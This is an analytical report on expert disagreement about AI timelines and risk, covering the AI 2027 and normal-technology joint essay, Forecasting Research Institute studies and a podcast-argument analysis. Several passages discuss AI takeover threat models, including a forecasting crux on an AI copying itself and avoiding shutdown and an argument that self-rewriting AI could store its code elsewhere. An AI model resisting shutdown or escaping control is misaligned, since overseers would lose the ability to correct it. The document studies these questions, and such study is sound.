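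In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted an essay about what they agreed on, and Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (also of the AI Futures Project) worked on it with them. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

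Much of the essay depends on the concept of "strong AGI", which is defined more strictly than AGI usually is. The term refers to systems that can learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and for less money. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether it will come that soon.

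Their shared forecasts were more specific:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark that the developers of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 cited in their technical reports. This could even hold for the ARC-AGI tests, which measure reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.
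- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The *AI 2027* team agreed to the 2029 date "only barely". Their medians for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. When they published *AI 2027*, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031, all later than the date in the scenario. If they had kept those earlier medians, Kokotajlo might not have been able to sign.

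The two sides also interpreted the benchmark forecast differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure the underlying job badly, and that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. *AI 2027* accepts a gap between scores and usefulness, but considers it smaller than they do. It treats some tests of AI research skills as important evidence of how close AI is to automating that research.

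The authors agreed that governments should require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should check systems during and at the end of training. They wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbors for outside researchers, and more technical expertise inside government. They opposed letting current AI run critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers, but considered the spread of AI through the economy generally good. They also agreed that rapid, secret gains in AI capability would be dangerous and might be catastrophic.

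Legal scholars would call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. An audit appeals to Kokotajlo as an early warning of a system that might take over, and to Narayanan as a way to reduce uncertainty about a powerful but manageable tool. These reasons still affect how much weight each side gives a measure. Both sides think that alignment is unsolved and that developers should treat every AI as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to manage the danger, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail against a superhuman system.

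### The forecasts a year later

| Shared forecast of November 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match experts on existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Coming true, probably early |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Already wrong in mathematics |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but the AI Futures Project no longer holds it |
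| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Open, and true so far |
| AI may still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029 | Open |

The benchmark forecast looked bold for ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the reasoning tests. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The joint essay's forecast is about one system that needs no tuning for each task, so the standard scores are the better comparison. They are still below the human level, but the forecast has a year or two left.

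The forecast about science has fared worst. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which settles how the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On December 2 Anthropic posted a proof, found by one of its internal models, that resolves the decades-old invariant subspace problem. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and it passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. People still chose the problems, but the models found the arguments, and the forecast was that AI would not be able to do that part of the work on its own.

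A defender of the forecast could say that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory experiment. That is a reasonable limit on what the proofs show, but the forecast that all five *AI 2027* and normal-technology authors wrote covered new science in general until early 2029.

The evidence on research automation is harder to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A small team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the results, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth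 in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the speedup. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speedup over the next year.

The doubling is an uncertain estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is of little use for judging messier work. Readers also have to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

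METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was roughly the kind of audit that the joint essay had asked for, with better access than outsiders usually get. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Part of the concern about secrecy in the joint essay still applies because of the redactions.

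METR's finding does not contradict the shared forecasts. The joint essay predicted that partial automation would speed up research, but not dramatically, and a doubling may or may not count as dramatic. The finding did, however, persuade the AI Futures Project to abandon one of those forecasts.

### How each side has revised its view

For most of 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that AI was progressing more slowly than its scenario had predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research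 was also below the scenario's, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start.

In August the AI Futures Project adopted a method that shows how much its dates depend on that speedup. The method subtracts 1 from the factor by which AI speeds up coding and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the doubling took five months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to a factor of 20. Going from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. Few people outside the companies can measure the speedup or how fast it is growing.

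Using an outside estimate from METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, or roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, a speedup that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

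They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. That is the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Such AI is close to the joint essay's "strong AGI", so the two sides no longer agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They want the industry to pause or slow down, followed by an international agreement, as in their scenario *AI 2040*.

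The update was released in a rush, with a warning that it might contain modeling errors. Its methods also give dates more than a year apart. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while extrapolating employees' reports of their own speedup gives mid-2028. The 1.7 figure depends on METR's central estimate. If the same 80% share applied to the lower estimate of 1.4, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

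Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more basic objection. Tadepalli largely agreed with METR's report in an earlier explainer, but thinks people have concluded too much from it. METR studied whether AI can automate AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything, because that step may require data from fields other than AI research. METR's report has no evidence on that step. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the speedup came from more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training.

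This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it leaves the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman researcher mostly standing.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views less. In the guide, written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, they said that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and that their thesis did not depend on this question. They also said that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt the thesis, which is that effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. By that standard, the proofs of 2026 and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are not evidence against it.

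One of their more concrete predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating is not necessarily against the donor's interests, but the result is some evidence against their prediction.

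Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. Their first research question is now how to measure progress toward AI that automates AI research. They say they take this prospect seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most such forecasts, and they want to test the claims. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is the best direct evidence for their view, but it comes from a single round of tests and will soon be out of date.

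The new essay places people on two axes, how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously. The essay puts some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down, in the same group. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and try to protect existing institutions from disruption, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The missing quadrant consists of people who take both seriously. If AI discovers drugs quickly but clinical trials remain slow, they would ask how to make trials faster. The 2025 essay argued mainly against people who expected superintelligence, so the new essay's criticism of people who defend the status quo is a change of emphasis.

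### Why agreement on the next few years did not spread

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology both predict better tools, uneven reliability and gradual adoption until AI can do nearly all of AI research, so most of what happened in 2025 could not show which was right. They disagree about what happens to the pace of progress, inside and outside the laboratory, after that threshold. Both sides placed the threshold after 2029 for their shared forecasts. One side now expects to reach it in 2027, so they no longer agree even about the next few years.

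Narayanan and Kapoor give a further reason why compromise is difficult. They argue that each text presents a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology affects society, so anyone who mixes parts of the two risks contradicting themselves. They infer that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. The two sides also disagree about which questions make sense. The *AI 2027* team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and counts it as a weakness that they have no scenario to offer. The pair reply that writing such scenarios only makes sense if you already hold the *AI 2027* view, because people's choices can still produce very different futures.

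Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. He argued that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had meant people equipped with data, training and software, whose abilities improve as their tools do. They concluded that the two sides were talking past each other and declined to write a point-by-point reply. The sides even disagree about the present. Many AI enthusiasts think people are adopting AI at record speed, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual statistics confuse access with use.

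The claim that no middle ground exists is probably too strong. As Tadepalli's argument allows, someone can consistently believe that AI will automate AI research within a couple of years and that superintelligence will still take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this person already agrees with them, since their thesis allows for AI that improves itself. But then "normal technology" includes a future in which one company does research many times faster than its rivals, and governments might want to prepare for that quite differently than for the spread of electricity.

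Both sides have described what would count against their views. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within the next decade would prove them wrong, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself. The AI Futures Project has committed to much earlier dates. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and several years then pass without AI that outperforms experts in other fields, that will be strong evidence against its causal story. If no such researcher arrives, its forecast will have failed, but the two sides will still disagree about what would happen after one did.

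## Forecasters and AI risk specialists in an eight-week exchange

More than two years before the joint essay of November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a longer and more structured exchange. It paid 22 people to spend eight weeks working out why some of them saw a serious chance that AI would wipe out humanity this century while others thought it almost impossible. By the end, each group could explain the other's arguments, but neither had changed its view much.

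The eight-week exchange followed up the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 people forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Roughly half were specialists in such risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

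Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed studied the reasons for their disagreement together. The study took place in April and May 2023, and the institute released the report in 2024.

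The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project. The concerned group therefore represents one network more than it represents everyone who worries about AI.

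The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for questions that might change their minds. The median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

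Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. During the exchange, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Outside events explain a good deal of even that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one changed an estimate to correct a typo.

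Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. In a closing survey, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and each group's lists for its opponents closely matched the opponents' own. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group's understanding of their views, although some still thought the other side had misread them. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

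### How to score a crux

The participants and organizers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that will have answers by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four more carefully worded ones. For every question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of an existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organizers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

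They could do this because the two possible answers have to average back to the person's current estimate. In the report's example, a participant who puts the risk at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

Someone who expected to end up at 20% on average after hearing the answer would already have a reason to say 20% today.

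Since the average change is always zero, the score must measure how far the estimate moves in either direction. It uses a logarithmic scale because the researchers think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Their figures match entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, which for a probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when a person is certain. The participant at 25% starts with an entropy of 0.811. It would fall to 0.335 after a yes and rise to 0.878 after a no, so its expected value is 0.769. Learning the answer is therefore expected to remove 0.042, or about 5% of the participant's uncertainty. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

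That example is typical of the best questions the project found. The median concerned participant's best question scored about 5%, and the median skeptic's about 10%.

A different score measures whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts closer. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%. Both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but the first gives that growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk.

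The project's best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The table shows this question and three others. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row do not average together exactly as one person's estimates would.

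| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their view of AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their view of AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
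| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The first row shows why even the best shared crux does little to settle the disagreement. A yes would multiply the median skeptic's risk estimate by ten, but that skeptic gives a yes only a 1% chance, so the estimate will most likely stay about the same. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also cannot, without contradiction, see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary of the project, if one question could be expected to end a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

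Some popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group. They included whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and whether the government would require companies to test AI models before releasing them. The concerned participants gave the testing requirement an 80% chance and the skeptics gave it 10%, but learning the outcome would not change either group's median estimate of catastrophe.

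Among the questions due by 2030, the highest-scoring one for the median skeptic was whether superforecasters would change their view of AI risk, and for the median concerned participant it was whether respected alignment researchers would. Participants may be deferring to people they trust, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they treat a change of mind by those people as a sign that important evidence has appeared. Either way, each group mainly watches its own experts, and the median skeptic would not change their view at all if the alignment researchers changed theirs.

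### Agreement about the destination

The groups were much closer on some questions about the long run. The skeptics saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned participants saw an 88% chance. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance.

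They disagreed about how fast one would lead to the other. The organizers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Not everyone would regard this displacement as bad. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether the question covered a world in which people chose to defer to AI advisers that served them well, so some of the 405-year gap may come from different readings of it.

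The gap persists under a less strict threshold than existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, and the median skeptic put it at 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations on four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. All four concern forecasts or causal claims, not values. The groups also had different underlying assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the record of what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

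The concerned participants also gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations. Skeptics stressed that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. One concerned participant argued that avoiding extinction looks "conjunctive", meaning that many separate things have to go right. Either assumption makes the outcome it applies to look unlikely, because if ten independent things each have a 90% chance of happening, all ten happen only 35% of the time.

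More data on AI capabilities may not settle this disagreement, since it is partly about what should count as evidence. The organizers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so typical members of either camp may be easier to persuade.

### A 1% risk and a 25% risk

One skeptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high". Another said that for skeptics "a 1% risk is a high risk", and a third objected to being called a skeptic because they were also concerned about the risk.

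If many skeptics think this way, the gap between the forecasts matters less for policy than it seems. In the four-person example at the start of this report, Carla supports a safety rule at any risk above 0.5% because she considers the loss very large. Two people who share her values but estimate the risk at 1% and 25% could both support that rule without resolving their disagreement about the future of AI.

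But this only works for measures whose cost is small relative to the danger. On Carla's figures, a rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a cost of up to 2 units at a 1% risk and up to 50 units at a 25% risk. Both people would accept a rule that costs 1, such as a requirement to report accidents. They would disagree about a rule that costs 10, which might be a long halt to AI development, so the forecast would matter there. The skeptic who saw no difference must either have been thinking of low-cost measures or reject this kind of calculation. The project collected forecasts, not policy preferences, so it can't show how many participants would have agreed.

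### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters and the specialists had been about equally accurate, and that both had clearly beaten educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, they underestimated AI progress on three standard benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters expected the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it came in 2025.

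The two groups' equal accuracy gives outsiders no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. The error they shared weakens the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. It matters less for the skeptics' other arguments, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, because they already expected powerful AI this century.

The institute now tracks opinion with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those of AI company heads. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

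In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

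These are modest changes, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date for the agreement was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. These dates are for when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as when AGI will arrive. Similar wording has caused trouble before, when the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* because it had misreported the answers to a similar question.

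The panel may still be underestimating short-term progress. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

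### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its expert panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2030 chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

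Those with high forecasts pointed to AI's rapid progress on mathematical tests and to a prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be close to solving one of the problems. Many with low forecasts thought that current AI could apply known techniques but not come up with the new ideas such a problem needs. One cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

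On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

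The forecast has not officially come true, though. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof was released without a paper, and one would have to appear by the end of 2028 for recognition to be possible by the end of 2030. The only prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, told Reynolds that the two-year wait had led him to give 2027 only a 2% chance. His 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median, mostly because he took Hassabis seriously.

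The median alone doesn't show why experts gave their answers. An expert who answered 10% because of the Clay institute's rules may still turn out to have been right, while one who gave the same figure because they thought AI could not do creative mathematics was wrong.

In 2023 the skeptics thought AI was twice as likely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 as the concerned group did. They also did not consider the question important. By their figures, if AI did solve such problems by then, the median skeptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would be 0.12%.

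## What podcast guests, AI researchers and economists disagree about

The eight-week exchange traced disagreement over AI risk to forecasts and causal claims, but it involved only 22 people. Three larger studies looked at other groups. One used language models to break down arguments that podcast guests had made. Another surveyed AI researchers, and the third surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Podcast guests also disagreed among themselves mainly over what AI will do and why, as did economists. But the economists and the public wanted very different policies despite giving similar forecasts.

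### Arguments from 493 podcast episodes

Koçak and colleagues analyzed 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, independently broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. Of the 1,943 resulting conclusions, 87 were optimistic about existential risk and 106 were pessimistic. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, more than 9,000 pairs in all, including arguments from speakers who had never talked to each other.

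For each pair, the models checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. They labeled a clash "derivative" if it would disappear once the speakers settled another clash, and "root" otherwise.

One example is the comparison of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun's argument has 15 premises. He expects AI to improve in small steps, so developers can add guardrails to a system as smart as a cat before they build anything smarter. He compares this to turbojets, which engineers made safe by refining their designs for decades without any general theory of safety. He also argues that people can use good AIs against any that go rogue, and that every past technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures.

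Yampolskiy's argument has eight premises. He argues that to guarantee permanent safety, developers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added his unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs for that long. An AI that rewrites itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, which would invalidate any guarantee about its behavior. Developers would have no chance to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

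The models found seven disagreements between the two arguments, three of which do not depend on any of the others. Two of these were already described: the forecast of whether safety measures can keep pace, and the causal question of whether good AIs could undo the damage done by bad ones. The third is the factual question of whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to dangers that allow no second chance. The other four, including whether better AI is automatically safer AI, all depend on the forecast about safety measures.

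The labels overlap. The causal and factual roots both set a claim of LeCun's against Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, so they are nearly the same question. Whether an old pattern will hold for a new danger could also count as a forecast.

The models may also have missed a dispute over values. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. A person could believe both, since the risks of turbojets are manageable even though nobody can guarantee that one will never fail. That person would still have to decide how small a chance of extinction is acceptable, and LeCun and Yampolskiy may disagree about that.

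### What a base rate adds

If 40% of root clashes are causal, that could just mean that guests make a lot of causal claims. Koçak and colleagues therefore compare each figure with a base rate, the share of all the premises in the two arguments that belong to that type. This is how often each type would come up if clashes fell on premises at random.

LeCun and Yampolskiy use 23 premises between them: 12 factual, seven causal, three forecasts and one definition. If their disagreements fell on these premises at random, 52% would be about facts and 13% about forecasts. Of their three root disagreements, one was factual, one causal and one about a forecast, or 33% each. Forecasts therefore divided them more than their share of the premises would suggest, and facts less.

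Three roots are too few to draw conclusions from, so Koçak and colleagues averaged the shares over 7,477 pairs on existential risk, and did the same for jobs and AI companionship. The table shows the share of root clashes of each type, with the base rate in brackets.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
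| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Disputes over values and disputes over facts are both rarer than their base rates. The low figure for facts is partly to be expected, because people who want to persuade tend to start from facts that the other side accepts. That habit presumably affects all three debates, so comparing them is more informative than looking at this figure alone.

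In the debate about jobs, almost half of the roots of disagreement are forecasts. Optimists expect technology to create more jobs than it destroys, as it usually has. Pessimists think AI will break this pattern because it can now do cognitive work. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio are an unusual pair because they agree that AI will eliminate jobs, and none of the roots of their disagreement is a forecast. They disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about whether the change is worth the harm to social stability, and whether it calls for urgent action even if it is good on average.

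Guests who sound like opponents on AI companions are often making separate claims. Only 26% of the opposing pairs on companionship contradicted each other at all, against 82% on existential risk. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, argued that talking to an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute Kuyda's measurements, but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is the same kind of good as comfort from a person. Disputes over causal claims are still the most common type in this debate. Disputes over values and definitions both exceed their base rates, but the debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so either difference could be due to chance. The 33.4% for values also covers all clashes, not only root clashes.

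### What the podcast study can show

The speakers are all people Lex Fridman chose to invite on his podcast. Koçak and colleagues describe them as experts and "expert-adjacent", and note that the podcast favors scientific and technological arguments. A program that invited more union organizers, clergy or people denied a benefit by an algorithm might have produced more disputes over values. The interviews also span eight years, and some predate ChatGPT. Each conclusion on existential risk appears in dozens of pairs, so the 7,477 comparisons provide less evidence than their number suggests, although the margins of error account for this.

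The many value premises that speakers left unsaid are a harder problem. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recover and count these premises, and that the eight-week exchange, which gave hidden values plenty of time to surface, led to the same conclusion. The second point is stronger, because the models add only the premises an argument needs to make sense. They would miss a value that led someone to an opinion but plays no part in their argument for it.

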